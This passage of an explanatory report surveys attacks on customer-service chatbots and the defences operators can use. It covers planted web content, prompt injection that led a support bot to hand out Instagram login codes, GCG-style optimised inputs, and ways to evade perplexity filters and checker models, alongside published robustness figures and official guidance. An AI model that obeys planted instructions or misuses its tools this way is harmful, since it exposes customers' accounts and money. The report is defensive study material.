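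The chatbot makes the deception more persuasive. A list of search results shows where each phone number came from, so a wary reader may notice that an airline's helpline appears on a university's website. Graphika found that an AI Overview mixed the scam number with legitimate advice and presented it as a main contact, which hides that warning sign.

Scammers may not be the only ones to use the method. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a network of fake local news sites across 14 US states that researchers believe was built to make chatbots favour certain candidates. Showing that the network changed chatbots' answers, let alone votes, would take separate evidence.

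### Do real attackers use optimised inputs?

None of these incidents is known to have involved the kind of input that GCG or an investigator model produces. The Instagram attackers wrote a plain request. De Ceukelaire used short instructions in ordinary English, and he and Ayoub say the work needed no automated scanners. Aurascape says the scammers it studied planted content on the web instead of using prompt injections or jailbreaks.

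The people behind Dark Sourcery optimised their pages as marketers do, adjusting wording, format and location so that AI systems would select the pages as sources. Nothing in the reports suggests that they computed gradients or searched for tokens that force a fixed reply. Their approach has the same goal as the laboratory attacks but relies on far less knowledge of the model.

The difficulty of using GCG explains much of this. It needs a long search and the model's parameters, and its inputs seldom work on other companies' closed models. A thief who can obtain an account with one polite sentence has no reason to use it. Thieves may have reason to search for adversarial inputs once companies have blocked the simpler attacks, and readable prompts like those of Lüdke and colleagues would then be more promising than gibberish.

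These few cases don't rule out that attackers already use optimised inputs. The cases became public because the victims were famous, a researcher gave a talk or anyone could find the false numbers. An attack through a private chat window leaves traces mainly in the operator's logs. Random tokens would stand out there, so their absence from public reports is some evidence that attackers aren't using them, but an operator might record an attack with a fluent machine-written prompt as ordinary fraud.

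## What operators can do, tested against these cases

Microsoft, DPD and the supplier of the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot responded to their incidents by switching the chatbot off. An operator that wants to keep its chatbot running can screen incoming messages, limit how many each person sends, choose a model that resists manipulation, check replies before customers see them, or limit the actions a reply can trigger. Only limiting those actions would have reliably protected the Instagram accounts.

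### Rejecting improbable text

Most inputs that GCG finds look nothing like a customer's message, and a language model can measure the difference. A filter computes the average log-likelihood per token of a message *x* with *n* tokens, and rejects the message if this score is below a threshold τ:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\;<\;\tau$$

Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, tested such a filter on four open models. They set the threshold τ so that the filter would reject the least probable tenth of 5,000 ordinary opening messages from chatbot users. For Llama-3-8B, τ was −5.93. Attack prompts from a search that rewarded fluent wording scored about −4.36 and passed. Without that reward, the search produced prompts that scored about −6.86, and the filter rejected most of them.

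The filter stopped every GCG attack, even on Mistral-7B, where GCG had succeeded for 77% of the harmful requests. It did not change the success rates of four methods, including inpainting, that produce readable prompts.

Rejecting a tenth of honest messages is also a serious drawback. If a service gets 100,000 messages a day and ten of them are gibberish attacks, the filter turns away about 10,000 ordinary messages to stop those ten. Lowering the threshold lets more gibberish through. An attacker who knows about the filter can also add its score to the search. In 2018, He and Glass included a similar term in their loss, and on the plainer Ubuntu model it lowered their hit rate under the average test by only about five percentage points.

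This filter would not have stopped any of the public incidents, because Bakke, the Instagram thieves and the people who planted phone numbers all wrote ordinary sentences.

The operator can instead alter each message before it reaches the model, since gibberish inputs are fragile. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks and defences, describe two ways to do this. One is to paraphrase the message. The other, called SmoothLLM, runs the model on several randomly altered copies and combines the results. Cherepanova and Zou found that changing two or more tokens broke over 90% of their inputs. If an altered copy still works one time in ten, and the copies succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least three copies out of five give the forced reply is

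$$\binom{5}{3}0.1^{3}\,0.9^{2}+\binom{5}{4}0.1^{4}\,0.9+0.1^{5}\approx 0.0086$$

That is under 1%, but the operator pays for five runs of the model instead of one, and ordinary replies may get worse. A plain instruction such as "repeat after me" would usually still work after the changes.

Lists of banned phrases are even weaker. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against relying on them, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

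### Limiting queries and hiding probabilities

The black-box searches of 2019 and 2020 needed thousands of queries. If an operator limits each user to one query every five seconds, the 12,500 queries that TDGPN may use on one target take about 17 hours. Collecting the 160,000 replies that the reverse network first learned from takes about nine days, and its reinforcement learning at least doubles that time. Once trained, the network needs at most 200 queries per target, which take about 17 minutes.

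Slowing the pace of queries does little to stop an attacker, who can leave a program running overnight. A daily cap is more effective. At 200 messages per account per day, 12,500 queries take two months and 320,000 take over four years. But someone with 100 accounts can send 12,500 in less than a day and 320,000 in 16 days, so the cap works only if the operator can stop one person from opening many accounts. Vassilev and colleagues suggest checking users' identities and banning those who appear malicious.

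Newer attacks need far fewer queries. The attack that achieved 53% of harmful goals on GPT-5 used 100 prompts per goal, which would take about eight minutes. An Instagram thief needed only a short conversation, and the scammers who planted phone numbers did not have to contact a chatbot.

David C advises operators to log the model's inputs, its outputs and the commands it issues, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and failed commands may reveal its early stages. The dealer's logs would have been well suited to detecting attacks this way, since people spent hours on attempts that mostly failed.

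An operator can also withhold token probabilities. Suppose a message gives the target response a probability of 1%. An attacker who can see token probabilities can learn this from very few queries. An attacker who sees only sampled text needs about 300 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the response even once, and under greedy decoding it may never appear. Vassilev and colleagues note that such restrictions can hinder legitimate uses, but customers of a support chatbot don't need token probabilities.

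Withholding output probabilities from users would have blocked TDGPN's search for single words, which depended on them. The reverse network used only the text of the replies, so it would have worked as before. Withholding probabilities also doesn't affect attackers who prepare their inputs on a downloaded model.

### Training the model to resist

Developers can also use adversarial training. He and Glass's negative training was an early version of this for dialogue models. A shop that rents its model from another company usually can't train it this way, so for most operators this defence means choosing a model carefully.

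Defences tested only against fixed attacks look stronger than they are, because a real attacker can switch to a method the developers did not try, such as inpainting against the MixAT model. Vassilev and colleagues report that new defences often appear very powerful until someone tries an unforeseen attack. They want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves and to report how much it reduces accuracy.

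They also cite a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues, that a long enough prompt can bring out a behaviour that training has made rare but not eliminated. They think testing is still worthwhile, because blocking the easy attacks can raise the effort required beyond what most attackers will make. That argument is good for a car dealer's chatbot, which mainly attracts people looking for a joke, but much weaker for a system that can hand over millions of accounts.

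Training also helps little when the reply an attacker forces is sometimes the right one, such as confirming a refund that is due or resetting the password of an account owner who has lost access to an old email account.

### Checking the reply

Software can check the model's reply before the customer reads it. This makes the attacker's wording less important, because an insult is just as easy to recognise whether it came from random tokens or a polite request. In *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, El Yadini (2026) describes a security exercise by the firm Quarkslab in which a support assistant leaked internal data despite its instructions, and concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix.

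Some checks need only ordinary code. A rule could block every web address and phone number not on the company's own list. It would have stopped the link in the LLaMA-2 translation attack, and it would stop a company's bot from repeating a false helpline number planted in a comment. Another rule compares the reply with the system prompt and blocks long matching passages, but it would miss a French translation of the prompt. Vassilev and colleagues describe this approach but consider such defences unproven.

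Judging whether a reply is abusive usually takes a second model. It would probably have caught most of Tay's insults and the DPD bot's swearing. But attackers can target the second model too, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that it may fail on the same inputs as the first. The chance that both fail is

$$P(\text{both fail})=P(\text{model fails})\times P(\text{checker fails}\mid\text{model fails})$$

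Suppose an attack gets a forbidden reply 2% of the time, and the checker normally misses 5% of forbidden replies. If the two failures are unrelated, one attempt in a thousand succeeds. If the attack also affects the checker, making it miss 60% of these replies, twelve in a thousand succeed.

A false reply can also look harmless out of context. A checker that received only the "yes" from Aesthetify's chatbot could not have detected that it was false. The checker would have needed the question too, but passing on the question lets an attacker send text to the checker.

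### Leaving decisions to ordinary code

The operator can also arrange things so that a forced reply has no effect. The model talks to the customer, while ordinary software decides on prices, refunds and account changes. A refund could work like this:

1. The customer asks for a refund, and the model passes on a request that contains only an order number.
2. The software takes the customer's identity from the login, not from the conversation, and checks that the order belongs to that customer.
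3. It applies the shop's rules on dates and amounts.
4. If a refund is due, it pays the card that the customer used for the purchase, and sends a standard message with the amount.

An attacker can still make the model write "full refund", as Geiping and colleagues did with LLaMA-2, but the code blocks an improper payment however well the attack works.

For the one-dollar Tahoe, the software would have taken the price from the dealer's database. For Instagram, it would have sent reset codes only to an address already on the account. That rule would also lock out an owner who has lost access to that address. Such owners need a slower route, perhaps with a waiting period and a warning to the old address, and the company has to protect that route as carefully as the usual one.

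David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider lacks. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that the risk in a language model will remain. Operators should therefore assume that an attacker could use every tool the model can use, and estimate the possible damage on that basis.

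David C takes a practical rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For example, while reading a stranger's email, a support agent should have no access to login codes or anything else the stranger could not open. This rule would have stopped the theft of codes that Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe, even if the model had followed the planted instructions.

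Vassilev and colleagues suggest using several models with different permissions, or letting a model deal with untrusted sources only through a narrow interface. Suppose one model reads incoming emails and can output only an order number and one of eight categories, such as "late delivery". A second model has the tools and receives only those two items. An email about a given order can then lead to only eight results, however it is written. An operator can check each one to make sure it does no serious harm, whereas the reachable set of an ordinary chatbot is far too large to inspect.

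These limits don't control what the bot says, so it can still insult a customer or invent a fare rule, and the operator may be liable. Standard messages written by people help with prices and policies, but the more of them an operator uses, the less it needs a language model. David C writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

### How current models do

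Developers publish some test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards report how often prompt injections succeed against Claude models working as agents. VentureBeat took the figures for Opus 4.6 from the February 2026 card, and later compared Opus 4.8 with an OpenAI model. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, took the coding figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 from the June card. The tests of these two models used an adaptive attacker, which changed its approach in response to what the model did.

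| Model | Task | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | coding in a restricted setting, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | operating a computer screen, one attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | operating a computer screen, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Opus 4.8 | web browsing | 0.5% with safeguards |
| Opus 4.8 | coding | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | coding | 0.41% |

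The task matters as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in restricted coding but often failed when it operated a screen. Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success, but more slowly than if every attempt were equally likely to work. If each attempt on the screen task had the same independent 17.8% chance, the chance of at least one success would reach 79% after eight attempts. The actual rate was still slightly below that after 200, so some attacks or situations must have been much harder than others.

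Low success rates need similar care. If each attempt has a 0.41% chance of success on average, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is up to 56%. That chance would be lower if the successes were concentrated in a few weak spots.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 differently, using known attacks on connectors, which bring in data from services such as email. VentureBeat reports a robustness score of 0.963, where 1 is perfect, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. These scores can't be compared with Anthropic's, because an attacker who adapts is harder to resist than a fixed list of attacks. For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, the security company NeuralTrust reports scores of 1.000 on connectors and 0.910 on function calling, where the model issues commands to other software. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same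 pattern, with few failures against attacks sent directly through chat and more against those that came through tools and outside content. This is a problem for operators of support agents, because those agents depend on both tools and outside content.

Newer models are usually more robust, but not in every respect. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5's largest safety gains as an agent were in resisting prompt injection. In September OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and attempts by internal and external testers. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, also from September, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. An operator that switches to a newer model therefore has to repeat its own tests.

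Outside testers have found weaknesses as well. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran four families of automated jailbreak attack on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful goals. It counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models agreed, which guards against the inflated success rates a single judge can give. It found that sustained automated attacks could still break well-tested models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests prompt injection in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor is a security vendor with a commercial interest in finding such attacks, but testing on realistic tasks is sensible.

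These tests mostly count harmful answers and hijacked actions. A shop that wants to know how easily a customer can make its bot quote a false price has to test that itself, with its own system prompt and tools.

### What official bodies ask

The NCSC bases its advice on a comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the commands so that the database never runs it as a command. Language models have no such separation, so David C warns that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Training a model to prioritise instructions, or marking which text is data, makes attacks harder but not impossible. David C therefore tells buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection,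 and fears a wave of breaches like the one that followed the spread of SQL databases on the web.

NIST reaches much the same conclusion. Since current defences don't give full protection, Vassilev and colleagues propose designing systems on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if attackers can reach it. Both documents focus mainly on limiting the damage, which fits the incidents of 2026 well. Neither is binding, and NIST states that its guidance is voluntary.

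Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their protections must cover adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs designed to make a model err. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. The duty would normally cover a tool that scores job applicants' CVs, but not an ordinary shop or airline chatbot.

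*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models. One difficulty is applying the phrase "unauthorised third parties" to chatbots. Customers have permission to send messages, so it is unclear whether someone who sends a trigger input through the normal chat window counts as unauthorised.

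Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed it. According to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay, according to the regulation, is the late arrival of technical standards. The Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT notes, but they cover matters such as marking AI-generated content and don't require a chatbot to withstand attacks.
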